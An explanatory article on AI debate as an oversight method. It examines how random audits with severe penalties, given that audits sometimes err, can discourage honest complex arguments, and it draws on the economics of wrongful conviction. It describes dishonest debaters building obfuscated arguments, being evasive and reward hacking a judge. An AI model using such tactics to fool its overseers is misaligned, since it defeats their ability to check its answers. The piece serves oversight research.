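# How mistaken audits and severe penalties discourage honest complex arguments in AI debate

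## AI debate, audits and the case for severe penalties

AI debate is a method for training AI models on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot check unaided. Two models, called debaters, argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and training rewards the debater the judge picks. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) because people giving ordinary feedback can reward good answers only when they can recognise them.

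A known weakness of AI debate is that a long argument can contain a flaw that neither side can find. One way to discourage such arguments is to select a few at random, audit them very thoroughly, and deduct a lot of reward from debaters whose arguments fail. But even thorough audits can be wrong. If they sometimes reject sound arguments, a debater with a long, sound argument has a reason to shorten it or say very little.

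### The debate game

In the original version, both debaters see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

This can help a judge who knows far less than either debater, because the debaters narrow the dispute themselves. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program while a second model reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step, a call to a software library. By the end they disagree only about which version of the library the live system runs, which the judge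 can look up without reading the rest of the code.

The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical matter, true in some settings and perhaps not in others. Where it holds, the best way to win is to tell the truth. They also proved that, with perfect play, a judge who can only make quick checks still reaches the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it runs. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack.

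Researchers now use debate to train models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which one model writes solutions to mathematics problems, a critic attacks them, and a weaker model judges. The judge votes eight times on each solution. If six votes favour the solution, its author receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Debate training held off reward hacking (learning to fool the judge instead of solving the problem) for much longer than training a single model against the same judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, but weaker AI judges mostly saw no comparable gain and sometimes got worse.

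### Obfuscated arguments

Narrowing the dispute works only if the honest debater knows where to narrow it. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that the dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a wrong answer whose flaw neither debater can find with reasonable effort. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats such arguments as the main way debate could fail to reach the verdict that a full check would have reached.

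The smallest example concerns factoring. RSA-2048 is a published number of 617 digits, the product of two large primes that nobody has made public. Standard tests prove that it isn't prime without finding those factors, so both debaters can know that factors exist. Suppose the dishonest debater must argue that the number is prime. It picks some number X and makes two claims (this is a slightly tightened form of the original):

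- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor between X and its own square root.

Every number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so if both claims were true, RSA-2048 would be prime. It isn't, so the honest debater knows that one claim is false, but it cannot tell which. A debater that could always tell could find the factor in about a thousand rounds by halving the range each time. The trick fails with a small number like 91, because a few divisions reveal the factor 7.

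The dishonest debater knows that its conclusion is false, but it doesn't know which step fails either, so even a full confession would not help the judge find the flaw.

The example assumes that factoring stays hard. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judged in September 2026 that RSA-2048 was still beyond the reach of non-quantum computers, but Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) have since reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If factoring becomes easy, the example would work as well with another problem whose solution is known to exist but is hard to find.

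Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to work in a real debate, because the honest debater could point out that factoring is notoriously hard, so failing to find an error in those two claims means little. They were more worried about their physics questions. They thought it was possible to construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying that they could not distinguish from an honest one, and they describe a general recipe. The debater picks a supporting claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that is probably true if the debater's answer is right but true only about half the time if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts it, builds on it, and repeats. After ten such choices in defence of a wrong answer, the chance that all ten claims are true is about one in a thousand, if they are independent. The debater has then very likely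 acquired several false premises without knowing which, and with enough false premises it can defend almost anything.

The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano mapped out one honest argument and had about 30 claims with less than half of it written down. A dishonest opponent can always reply that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere.

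Checking part of a long argument is unlikely to expose a single error. If an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and the judge has time to check ten at random, the judge finds the bad step 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, every step the judge checks is correct, so the judge can't distinguish the argument from a sound complex argument, meaning a correct argument with too many steps for the judge to check in full.

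### Rare checks and large penalties

Checking all 1,000 steps would settle the matter. But Barnes and Christiano observe that anyone able to do that every time would not need an elaborate debate, because the debaters could write out their whole arguments and a checker could go through them. Fully checking one argument in a hundred takes much less work.

Some researchers have changed the rules of debate, as in prover-estimator debate, where one debater assigns probabilities to the other's claims. Deterrence can leave the rules of argument unchanged. After some debates, chosen at random, an overseer orders an audit, which is a closer check of the argument that takes more resources and ends in a flag or a pass. A debater whose argument is flagged receives a penalty. Deterrence suits obfuscated arguments rather well, because a debater that knows its conclusion is false can expect a thorough audit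 to find a flaw, even if the debater doesn't know where the flaw is.

The case for making the penalty large comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats an offence as a gamble. Someone gains Y from the offence, faces a probability p of conviction, and pays a fine f if convicted. Their expected income from the offence is

p(Y − f) + (1 − p)Y = Y − pf.

The expected punishment is therefore pf, the probability times the severity. Becker (1992), in *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, traces the idea to a day in the 1960s when he was late for a student's oral examination and had to choose between a car park and an illegal space on the street. He weighed the chance and size of a fine against the price of the car park, and parked illegally. He then realised that the city had probably made a similar calculation in deciding how often to inspect parked cars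 and how large to make the fines.

Raising p, the probability of conviction, requires the city to pay for more police, judges and juries, while raising the fine f costs little. The city can therefore save money by halving its inspections and doubling the fine, which leaves the expected punishment pf unchanged. If offenders care only about the average outcome, the formula allows the city to keep doing this until the probability is tiny and the fine is enormous.

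The same reasoning applies to debate, assuming for now that audits never err. If each argument has a 1% chance of being audited and the penalty is 100 units of reward, a debater who makes an obfuscated argument loses 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit on average. Auditing every argument with a penalty of 1 unit would produce the same average loss but require a hundred times as many audits.

Becker gave reasons not to rely on very rare convictions and very harsh punishments. People who enjoy risk respond more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. Neither reason obviously applies to a model in training. The usual reinforcement learning methods raise average reward, so the model is roughly risk-neutral, like the offender in the formula, and an automated audit need not become less likely to convict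 when the penalty is harsh. In theory, the argument for rare audits and severe penalties therefore looks stronger for models than for people.

A driver can fear a fine they have never paid, but a model in training mostly learns from the rewards it actually receives. At an audit rate of 1%, it may go through a hundred debates before its first audit. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which applies Becker's reasoning to language models, uses "incentive" to mean that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely, not that the model consciously reasons about its rewards. Statements that debaters "choose" an argument or are "deterred" from one should be read the same way.

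### What an audit can get right and wrong

The formula Y − pf covers only people who committed the offence. Becker said in the 1992 lecture that the state should also consider how likely it is to punish the innocent. Audits raise the same problem because they can flag sound arguments. An argument may be sound or flawed, and an audit may flag it or pass it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Audit flags the argument | Audit passes the argument |
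|---|---|---|
| **Sound argument** | Wrongful flag (probability w) | Correct pass (probability 1 − w) |
| **Flawed argument** | Correct flag (probability d) | Missed flaw (probability 1 − d) |

Four symbols are enough to describe the scheme:

- p, the audit probability, is the chance that a given argument goes to audit.
- w, the wrongful-flag rate, is the chance that an audit flags an argument which is in fact sound.
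- d, the detection rate, is the chance that an audit flags an argument which is in fact flawed.
- F, the penalty, is the reward a debater loses when an audit flags its argument.

In Becker's formula, p was the chance of conviction, but in the audit scheme it is the chance of an audit. A flawed argument is penalized only if an audit happens and finds the flaw, which has probability p × d, so the expected penalty is pdF. For a sound argument, which an audit wrongly faults with probability w, the expected penalty is pwF. With p at 1%, F at 100, d at 80% and w at 5% (invented figures), the expected penalty is 0.8 units for a flawed argument and 0.05 for a sound one. Raising F to 2,000 multiplies both by 20, to 16 units and 1 unit.

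Agarwal and colleagues work with the same four outcomes, applied to answers instead of arguments, and add a fifth in which the model declines to answer. They attach an illustrative value to each from the point of view of the person overseeing the training:

| Outcome | Value to the overseer |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, no flag | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer, flagged | 0.5 |
| No answer | 0.1 |
| Correct answer, flagged | −0.3 |
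| Wrong answer, no flag | −1.0 |

They intend the order to matter more than the sizes, and in that order a flagged correct answer ranks below no answer.

"False positive" has opposite meanings in neighbouring papers. Agarwal and colleagues use it for a correct answer that the auditor flags, which lawyers would call a type I error, the conviction of an innocent person. But many machine-learning papers, including the one by Kenton and colleagues, describe a judge who predicts whether an answer is correct. "Positive" then means "correct", and a false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts and training rewards. A low false-positive rate in such a paper is not evidence that sound arguments are safe from punishment. Calling the first error a "wrongful flag" and the second a "missed flaw" avoids the confusion.

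### The debater's options

In the earlier example of a model that wrote a change to a program, suppose the change works but showing why takes 400 steps. The model can set out all 400, which is a sound complex argument, or it can make a short claim such as "the change follows the usual conventions and passes its tests". The short claim may well be true, and it gives an audit very little to object to, but it gives the judge almost no evidence about whether the code has a hidden fault. If the change doesn't work, the model can make the same kind of short claim, or it can try an obfuscated argument, which might not be audited.

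A debater may offer a sound complex argument, an obfuscated argument, or a short, simple or evasive claim. Barnes and Christiano list evasiveness among the tactics of dishonest debaters in earlier experiments, who avoided precise answers and steered away from the weak parts of their case. They responded with a structured format in which each side must commit to explicit claims. Penalties based on mistaken audits could give honest debaters a reason to be evasive too. That would make debate less useful, since its purpose is to supervise models on questions that short arguments can't settle.

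The penalty F has to be large enough to give obfuscated arguments a negative expected payoff. How large can F be before honest debaters abandon sound complex arguments for short, simple or evasive claims?

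## How punishing the innocent weakens deterrence

Becker's formula gives the expected income from an offence, but whether someone offends also depends on what they can expect if they stay honest. If courts sometimes convict innocent people, an honest person risks punishment too, so staying honest becomes less attractive relative to offending.

As Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) recount in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, Harris (1970) added wrongful convictions to Becker's model by counting the harm they do to society. Png (1986) then showed that wrongful convictions also weaken deterrence, by exactly as much per percentage point as wrongful acquittals do.

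### Png's result

Consider a debater who can make either a sound complex argument or an obfuscated one. Before penalties, the obfuscated argument would earn an extra reward g, called the temptation. The expected penalty is pdF for the obfuscated argument and pwF for the sound one, so the sound argument pays better when

g < pF(d − w).

*Better that ten guilty persons escape* (Rizzolli and Saraceno, 2011) derives the same condition for crime, with the chance of arrest in place of the audit probability. If w is zero, the condition reduces to Becker's comparison between the gain from an offence and the expected punishment.

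Take the invented figures used earlier (p at 1%, d at 80%, w at 5%) and suppose the temptation is 1 unit of reward. The penalty must then exceed 1 / (0.01 × 0.75), or about 133 units. Other error rates give other minimums:

| Audit | d | w | d − w | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wrongful flags | 80% | 0% | 80 points | 125.0 |
| Original figures | 80% | 5% | 75 points | 133.3 |
| One more point of wrongful flags | 80% | 6% | 74 points | 135.1 |
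| One more point of missed flaws | 79% | 5% | 74 points | 135.1 |
| Many wrongful flags | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 250.0 |
| Almost no ability to tell arguments apart | 80% | 79% | 1 point | 10,000.0 |

A larger penalty can make up for wrongful flags as long as audits flag flawed arguments (at rate d) more often than sound ones (at rate w). If w equals d, no penalty works, and if w is greater than d, raising the penalty makes obfuscated arguments more attractive. So in this model wrongful flags raise the penalty the overseer needs, but they don't limit how large it can be. There is an upper limit only when the debater has a third option, such as making a short, evasive claim.

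The equality is between error rates, not numbers of mistakes. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, say Png's result means that convicting one more innocent person harms deterrence as much as acquitting one more guilty person. That is true only if the courts try equal numbers of innocent and guilty people. Suppose an overseer audits 900 sound arguments and 100 flawed ones. Raising the rate of wrongful flags by one percentage point adds nine mistakes, while raising the rate of missed flaws by one point adds one. The nine wrongful flags together reduce deterrence as much as the one missed flaw.

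An overseer can usually trade missed flaws against false alarms by changing how much evidence an auditor needs before flagging an argument. Suppose a cautious auditor flags 60% of flawed arguments and 2% of sound ones, a moderate auditor 80% and 5%, and a suspicious auditor 90% and 20%. The gaps between the two rates are 58, 75 and 70 points, so the suspicious auditor catches the most flawed arguments but deters them less than the moderate one. An auditor who flags everything deters no flawed arguments, because sound ones are flagged just as often. Rizzolli and Saraceno prove that, in general, deterrence is greatest at the standard of evidence that minimizes the sum of the two error rates.

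They also assume that people know the error rates exactly, whereas a model in training learns only from its own rewards. With p at 1% and w at 5%, a debater who always makes sound arguments will receive a wrongful penalty about once in 2,000 debates, and one who always makes obfuscated arguments will receive a deserved penalty about once in 125. In a short training run, a debater might never receive a wrongful flag, in which case the wrongful-flag rate could not affect what it learns. Over a long run, its average reward should come close to what the formula predicts.

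### Mistakes about the act and mistakes about identity

Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objected that Png's reasoning covers only some wrongful convictions. If a speed camera overestimates a car's speed, the driver may get a fine for speeding that never happened, which Lando calls a mistake about the act. If the camera measures the speed correctly but someone misreads the number plate, the wrong driver gets the fine, which is a mistake about identity.

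A misread number plate can get a driver fined for a stranger's speeding, whether or not they obey the limit. This risk lowers the payoff from obeying and from speeding by the same amount, so Lando argued that it leaves deterrence unchanged.

Garoupa and Rizzolli illustrate the dispute with an example. An offender has a 50% chance of being convicted and fined $50, so the expected fine is $25, and only crimes worth more than $25 are worth committing. If courts also convict 10% of innocent people of crimes that never happened, honest people lose $5 on average, and any crime worth more than $20 becomes worth committing. If the wrongful convictions are instead for crimes other people committed, offenders face the same risk, so both groups lose an extra $5 on average and the threshold returns to $25.

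Garoupa and Rizzolli replied that this leaves out the actual offender, who escapes punishment whenever a court convicts the wrong person of a real crime. If such mistakes reduce an offender's chance of conviction for their own crime from 50% to 40%, the threshold falls to $20 again. They concluded that identity mistakes leave deterrence unchanged only if mistakes about the act fall at a particular rate as identity mistakes rise, and they saw no reason to expect that.

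Lando had considered the real offender's escape when the wrong person is convicted in a 2004 working paper with the same title. Police who close one case move on to others and may catch someone else, and an acquittal can also end an investigation. Lando made the deliberately generous assumptions that there is one identity mistake for every ten offences and that correcting each one gives a 30% chance of catching the real offender. Eliminating all these mistakes would then add only about three percentage points to an offender's chance of punishment.

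The disagreement is about whether the real offender would otherwise have been caught. Convicting a stranger lowers a burglar's risk if it ends a search that would have found him, but not if the police would never have found him anyway. Obidzinski and Oytana's *Identity errors and the standard of proof* adds that each crime exposes other people to the risk of a mistaken conviction. Offenders have no reason to consider that risk, so in the paper's model people commit too many crimes.

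Lando and Mungan (2018), in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, again concluded that identity mistakes do not in themselves lower deterrence. They also questioned Png's result for mistakes about the act. A court can only convict people who come before it, and people who act lawfully come before it less often. Where punishment follows harm, careful people seldom cause harm and so seldom face trial. A 2015 working paper version gives the extreme case, in which acting lawfully makes the harm impossible, so there is no trial and no chance of wrongful conviction. Wrongful convictions then reduce deterrence less than wrongful acquittals do, or not at all.

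### Which mistakes a debate audit makes

Suppose an auditor reads a sound 400-step argument and wrongly decides that step 212 does not follow. This is a mistake about the act, because there is no flaw for anyone else to be responsible for. It reduces the payoff from arguing soundly in the way Png described.

Lando and Mungan's point about lawful people avoiding court does not apply if the overseer chooses audits at random, because sound and flawed arguments then have the same chance of an audit. Rizzolli and Saraceno make the same assumption about crime, giving a random tax audit as an example. The point would apply if the overseer ordered most audits after something went wrong, such as a program crashing. For example, if flawed arguments had a 1% chance of an audit and sound ones 0.2%, an extra percentage point of wrongful flags would reduce deterrence only a fifth as much as an extra point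 of missed flaws.

An audit can also find a real flaw and blame the wrong debater. In a long exchange, both sides may rely on a false claim, and the auditor has to work out who introduced it. This resembles a mistake about identity, but Garoupa and Rizzolli's reply is stronger here than it is for crime. Police who convict the wrong burglar might not have caught the right one anyway. But when an auditor has found a flaw and must blame one of two debaters, blaming the innocent one lets the guilty one off. If the auditor chooses wrongly 10% of the time, the chance that an audit penalizes the debater who introduced a flaw falls from 80% to 72%. With w still at 5%, the penalty needed rises from 133 to about 149 units.

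In a third case, the auditor blames the right debater but the wrong subclaim. If one penalty covers the whole argument, the mistake doesn't change how much reward the debater loses, so its incentives stay the same. But if training penalizes individual subclaims, the debater learns to avoid a sound one and keep the flawed one.

All of this assumes that the debater could have made a sound argument for its answer. Some training set-ups may assign a debater the wrong answer. That debater then has no sound argument to make, so wrongful flags affect only its honest opponent.

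### Why wrongful convictions might do more damage

The legal scholar William Blackstone wrote in 1769 that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Criminal courts still demand much stronger evidence than civil courts. If convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one weaken deterrence equally, deterrence gives no reason to prefer wrongful acquittals, and several economists have looked for one.

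Risk aversion may explain why wrongful convictions weaken deterrence more than wrongful acquittals do. Suppose someone has €10 and could steal another €10, and the fine is also €10. If they don't steal but a court wrongly fines them, they go from €10 to nothing. If they steal and are fined, they go from €20 to €10. Most people would mind losing their last €10 more. If satisfaction grows with the square root of money, the fine reduces the innocent person's satisfaction by 3.16 units and the thief's by 1.31. An extra percentage point of wrongful convictions then weakens deterrence about 2.4 times as much as an extra point of wrongful acquittals. Rizzolli and Stanca prove that wrongful convictions do more damage for anyone who is risk-averse, meaning that they mind losing a given sum more when they have less money.

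Loss aversion adds to this effect. People tend to judge outcomes against what they started with and to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. An innocent person's fine is a pure loss, while a thief's fine partly cancels a gain.

*In Dubio Pro Reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2014) argues that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence more than wrongful acquittals do, partly because of how people react to them. People often give too much weight to small probabilities, so they fear a wrongful conviction more than its real chance justifies. Innocent people also feel indignation at being punished unjustly, which makes the punishment worse for them.

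Guilt and shame do not have this effect. Offenders feel guilt whether or not a court convicts them, so guilt makes crime less attractive without changing the relative importance of the two errors. Shame falls on everyone a court convicts, so it works like a larger fine. Risk aversion also stops mattering if the gain from crime isn't money. Someone who commits a crime for revenge is no richer afterwards, so a fine hurts them as much as it would hurt an innocent person.

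### A laboratory test

Rizzolli and Stanca tested these ideas on students at the University of Milan–Bicocca. Each student decided whether to steal €10 from an anonymous partner, without knowing how much money the partner had. Thieves caught in the check that followed paid a €10 fine but kept the stolen money, and students who had stolen nothing could be given the same fine by mistake.

In the first study, 48 students each played ten rounds. When they started with €10 and the check made no mistakes, stealing and honesty paid the same, and 29.2% stole. When thieves escaped half the time, 81.3% stole. When honest students paid the fine half the time, 86.5% stole. When both error rates were 25%, 77.1% stole. In all three conditions with errors, stealing paid €5 more than honesty on average. Both kinds of error clearly increased theft, but the difference between 81.3% and 86.5% was only marginally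 significant (p = 0.08).

The second study had 144 new students, with 36 in each of four conditions, and each student made a single choice.

| Error in the check | Starting money | Result of honesty | Result of stealing | Students who stole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of thieves escape | €10 | €10 | €10 or €20 | 75.0% |
| Half of honest students pay the fine | €10 | €0 or €10 | €10 | 91.7% |
| Half of thieves escape | €0 | €0 | €0 or €10 | 94.4% |
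| Half of honest students pay the fine | €20 | €10 or €20 | €20 | 77.8% |

Among students who started with €10, theft was 17 percentage points higher when the check fined honest students than when it let thieves escape (p = 0.03), a difference of six people. The other two conditions changed the starting money to swap the level of wealth that came with each kind of error, and the pattern reversed. Once Rizzolli and Stanca accounted for how much satisfaction a student stood to gain from stealing, the kind of error made no significant difference. They found no evidence that loss aversion or a special dislike of wrongful punishment affected theft.

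Their explanation is ordinary risk aversion, but Nicita and Rizzolli give a reason to doubt that it applies to such small sums. If someone always refused a 50-50 bet to lose $10 or win $11 because each extra dollar mattered less to them, they would also have to refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or win any amount, however large. A simpler explanation may be that students stole to avoid going home with nothing. They received no fee for attending, and theft was highest in the two conditions where an honest student could end up with no money.

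The experiment is good evidence that wrongful punishment can make people less honest, but weaker evidence about exact trade-offs, because it used error rates of 25% and 50% and did not test small changes, such as a rise from 5% to 6%. *Judicial Error and Cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2014) used a different game, in which an authority punishes people who fail to contribute to a shared fund. It did not find that punishing contributors by mistake did more damage than letting non-contributors off.

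### Reasons that depend on human psychology

Loss aversion, indignation and the overweighting of small probabilities affect people but not a training algorithm that raises average reward. Such training also leaves a model roughly risk-neutral, unless the designers build risk aversion into the reward. Png's simple version, in which the two errors count equally, therefore fits a model trained in the usual way better than it fits people.

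Language models learn from human writing, so a model might imitate human caution if its instructions describe a severe penalty. Actually deducting reward during training could have a different effect.

Rizzolli and Saraceno's reason to worry more about wrongful convictions does not depend on psychology. Suppose a court already uses the standard of evidence that deters best, and then demands slightly more evidence. It convicts fewer innocent people and acquits more guilty ones. For a small change, the two effects on deterrence cancel out, but the court punishes fewer people in total. Society gains because prison is expensive for the state and painful for the prisoner. The more expensive and painful prison is compared with the harm from crime, the more evidence the court should demand.

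This argument applies only weakly to debate. Deducting reward from a model takes almost no resources, so an overseer gains little by doing it less often. For the argument to apply more strongly, wrongful flags would have to do some further harm, such as taking up staff time with appeals or causing debaters to stop making useful arguments.

### When more error calls for a milder punishment

In Png's model, less accurate courts need harsher punishments. *Optimal sentencing with recurring crimes and adjudication errors* (Guerra and Nilssen, 2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, criminals offend whenever they are free, and prison reduces crime only by keeping them locked up. The state chooses the sentence length that minimizes the total harm from crimes and from imprisoning innocent people.

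The answer depends on how bad a crime is compared with keeping one innocent person in prison for one period, such as a month. Guerra and Nilssen illustrate one of their conditions by setting several quantities to 5%: the share of criminals in the population, the chance of arrest in each period, and both error rates. With those values, their formulas give these results:

| Cost of one crime, in periods of wrongful imprisonment | Best sentence, in periods | Effect of more wrongful convictions | Effect of more wrongful acquittals |
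|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 0 | None | None |
| 1 to 3.6 | 0 to 21 | Shorter sentence | Shorter sentence |
| 3.6 to 100 | 21 to 400 | Shorter sentence | Longer sentence |
| 100 to 361 | More than 400 | Longer sentence | Longer sentence |

Guerra and Nilssen regard the last two rows as unrealistic because the sentences are so long, and conclude that more errors of either kind should normally mean shorter sentences. Their formulas support this better for wrongful convictions than for wrongful acquittals. More wrongful convictions call for shorter sentences up to a length of 400 periods, but more wrongful acquittals call for longer sentences once the length passes 21 periods, which is less than two years if a period is a month.

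A debater that loses reward keeps debating, so these sentence lengths cannot be converted into penalties. But the comparison with Png helps to explain when error should make punishment milder. In Png's model, punishing innocent people matters only because it makes crime more attractive, and a larger fine can correct that. Guerra and Nilssen's model also includes the direct harm that prison does to innocent people, which increases with the length of the sentence.

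In debate, the corresponding harm would be the loss of sound complex arguments. Png's comparison leaves out this kind of harm because it allows only two choices, while people often have more. Lando points out that a driver who distrusts a speed camera can drive well below the limit. A debater who distrusts the auditor can likewise make a short, evasive claim instead. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) models how mistaken sanctions affect harmless acts.

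## How mistaken punishment discourages useful conduct

One of Kaplow's examples of a harmless act is a shop's cut-price promotion. Competition law allows promotions but forbids predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out rivals. The two can look alike, and if courts sometimes punish honest promotions by mistake, a shop will probably stop running promotions rather than take up predatory pricing.

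### Chilling, overdeterrence and overcompliance

Chilling occurs when people give up useful conduct because someone might punish them for it by mistake. Png described a different effect, weakened deterrence, in which wrongful punishment makes innocent people more willing to offend.

The risk of a wrongful flag can push a debater from a sound complex argument to either a short claim or an obfuscated argument, depending on which has the higher expected score. Suppose the sound argument scores 3 units more than the short claim before penalties, but the risk of a wrongful flag lowers its expected score by 4 units, leaving it 1 unit below the short claim. If the obfuscated argument's expected score after penalties is 2 units below the short claim's, the debater makes the short claim, and the audit has discouraged a sound argument. If it is 1 unit above, the debater makes the obfuscated argument,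 and the audit has failed to deter obfuscation.

Png's comparison can't represent the first outcome because it has only two choices. Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* compares a model of that sort with one that includes chilling. In the simpler model, people either offend or abstain, and abstaining produces nothing of value, so the best standard of proof is the one that deters most. When harmless acts have some value, maximizing deterrence is no longer the right goal, because the risk of wrongful punishment also stops people from doing those acts.

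Some chilling may be a price worth paying. Suppose a larger fine prevents ten frauds, each with a net cost to society of 100, and also discourages five honest deals worth 20 each. Society gains 1,000 and loses 100. If a further increase prevents one more fraud but discourages 30 more deals, society gains 100 and loses 600. The further increase is overdeterrence, meaning deterrence so strong that the useful conduct lost outweighs the further harm prevented. (Kaplow uses the word more narrowly, for penalties that stop acts whose benefit to the person doing them exceeds the harm to others.)

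People can also overcomply, which means they continue an activity but take more care than is useful. For example, a shop might pay a lawyer to approve every discount, whereas a chilled shop would stop offering discounts.

### Kaplow's model of harmful and harmless acts

In Kaplow's model, some people have an opportunity to do something harmful and others have an opportunity to do something benign that resembles it. Events follow a fixed order:

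1. The government decides how much to spend on enforcement, how large the penalty is, and how strong the evidence must be before a court imposes it.
2. Each person learns which act is open to them and how much they would gain from it.
3. They decide whether to go ahead.
4. Officials examine a fraction of the acts, without knowing which are harmful.
5. A court penalizes everyone whose evidence is stronger than the threshold.

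Harmful acts tend to produce stronger evidence than benign ones, but some benign acts produce evidence as strong as some harmful acts do. Lowering the standard of evidence for punishment therefore leads to more punishment of both.

In the symbols already used for debate, officials examine an act with probability p, and the court then imposes a penalty F with probability d if the act was harmful and w if it was benign. People go ahead with a harmful act if it is worth more than pdF to them, and with a benign act if it is worth more than pwF. The penalty is a fine, which transfers money without destroying any, so fining an innocent person is not itself a loss in the model. Mistaken fines cause a loss by deterring benign acts.

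Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, works through what happens when a court lowers its threshold slightly:

| | Harmful acts | Benign acts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty before | 100 | 10 |
| Expected penalty after | 110 | 12 |
| Who stops | People who gain 100 to 110 | People who gain 10 to 12 |
| Harm to others from each act | 300 | 0 |
| Effect on society of each act stopped | Gain of about 195 | Loss of about 11 |

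Stopping a harmful act prevents a harm of 300, but the person who gives it up loses a benefit of about 105, so the net gain is 195. Whether the court should change its threshold depends on how many people would stop doing harm and how many would give up something benign. If 30 people stop doing harm and 400 give up something benign, society gains 5,850 and loses 4,400, or 11 for each benign act. If 600 give up something benign, the loss rises to 6,600, which exceeds the gain, and the court should have left its threshold alone.

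At the best threshold the two sides balance:

M(h − pdF) = kN(pwF).

Here h is the harm from one harmful act. M is the number of people who would give up the harmful act if its expected penalty rose by one unit, and N is the corresponding number for the benign act. When a lower threshold raises the expected penalty on harmful acts by one unit, the expected penalty on benign acts rises by k. In the table k is 0.2, because the expected penalty rose by 2 for benign acts and by 10 for harmful ones.

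In this model, a small risk of wrongful punishment does little damage because the first benign acts it deters are the ones worth least to the people doing them. Society would lose about 61 for each act deterred if the expected penalty on benign acts rose from 60 to 62, compared with about 11 if it rose from 10 to 12. The harm from chilling therefore grows faster than the expected penalty.

This reassurance about small risks depends on the model's assumption that a benign act benefits only the person who does it. That assumption fits debate badly. A debater might give up a sound complex argument to avoid losing a fraction of a unit of reward, while the judge loses the only good evidence for the right answer. Kaplow notes that the model could easily include benefits to other people. If it did, even mild chilling could do a lot of harm.

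Kaplow also treats people who might do harm and people who might do something useful as separate groups, whereas a debater chooses among a sound complex argument, an obfuscated one and a short claim. Kaplow expects that allowing such a choice would complicate the model without changing its main results. Deterring harm would bring more benefit, because some of the people deterred would do something useful instead. Discouraging useful acts would do more damage, because some people would turn to harmful ones.

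### Why the probability of guilt does not settle the matter

American civil courts usually ask whether the defendant is more likely than not to be liable, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Both standards concern the probability that a particular defendant did something wrong. The threshold of proof that Kaplow considers best depends instead on how people will behave once they know it, and can be far stricter or far more lenient than either standard.

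Suppose 10,000 more people start doing the benign act, and each gains so much from it that no plausible fine would deter them. The best threshold stays where it was, because these people will go ahead whatever the court does. But they now make up most of the people officials examine, so a defendant with borderline evidence is much more likely to be innocent than before. A court that insisted on a fixed probability of guilt would have to raise its threshold and would therefore deter fewer harmful acts.

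The more harm an act could do, the lower the best threshold of evidence for punishing it. If an act could poison a city's water supply, a low threshold may be best even though many of the people it catches are innocent. If the act is dropping litter, and fear of a fine would keep many people out of the park, the court should demand very strong evidence. The probability that the defendant is guilty doesn't measure how much harm a mistaken verdict would do in either case.

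A stricter standard of proof can increase the number of innocent people punished. Suppose 1,000 people want to do something harmless. Under a lenient standard, 10% of those who go ahead are fined by mistake. Only 100 take the risk, so 10 are fined. Under a stricter standard, the rate falls to 4%, but 600 go ahead, so 24 are fined. The stricter standard is still better for the group because 500 more people do something they value. Similarly, the number of wrongful flags in debate may fall only because debaters have stopped making sound complex arguments.

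### Harsher penalties with stricter proof

Raising the penalty alone discourages more benign acts, because it increases pwF. But Kaplow finds that raising the penalty while also adopting a stricter standard of proof can discourage fewer of them.

Suppose officials examine everyone, and a court punishes 80% of harmful acts and 5% of benign ones with a fine of 100. The expected fines are 80 and 5. The court then adopts a stricter standard, punishing 60% of harmful acts and 2% of benign ones, and raises the fine to 133. The expected fine is still about 80 for harmful acts but falls to about 2.7 for benign ones. The new policy deters harmful acts as much as before and discourages benign acts less, even though the fine is a third larger.

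This works because the stricter standard removed 60% of the wrongful punishments and only 25% of the deserved ones. If wrongful punishments had fallen only from 5% to 4%, the expected fine for benign acts would have risen to 5.3. The combination therefore helps if mistakes mostly happen in borderline cases, but not if the court is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

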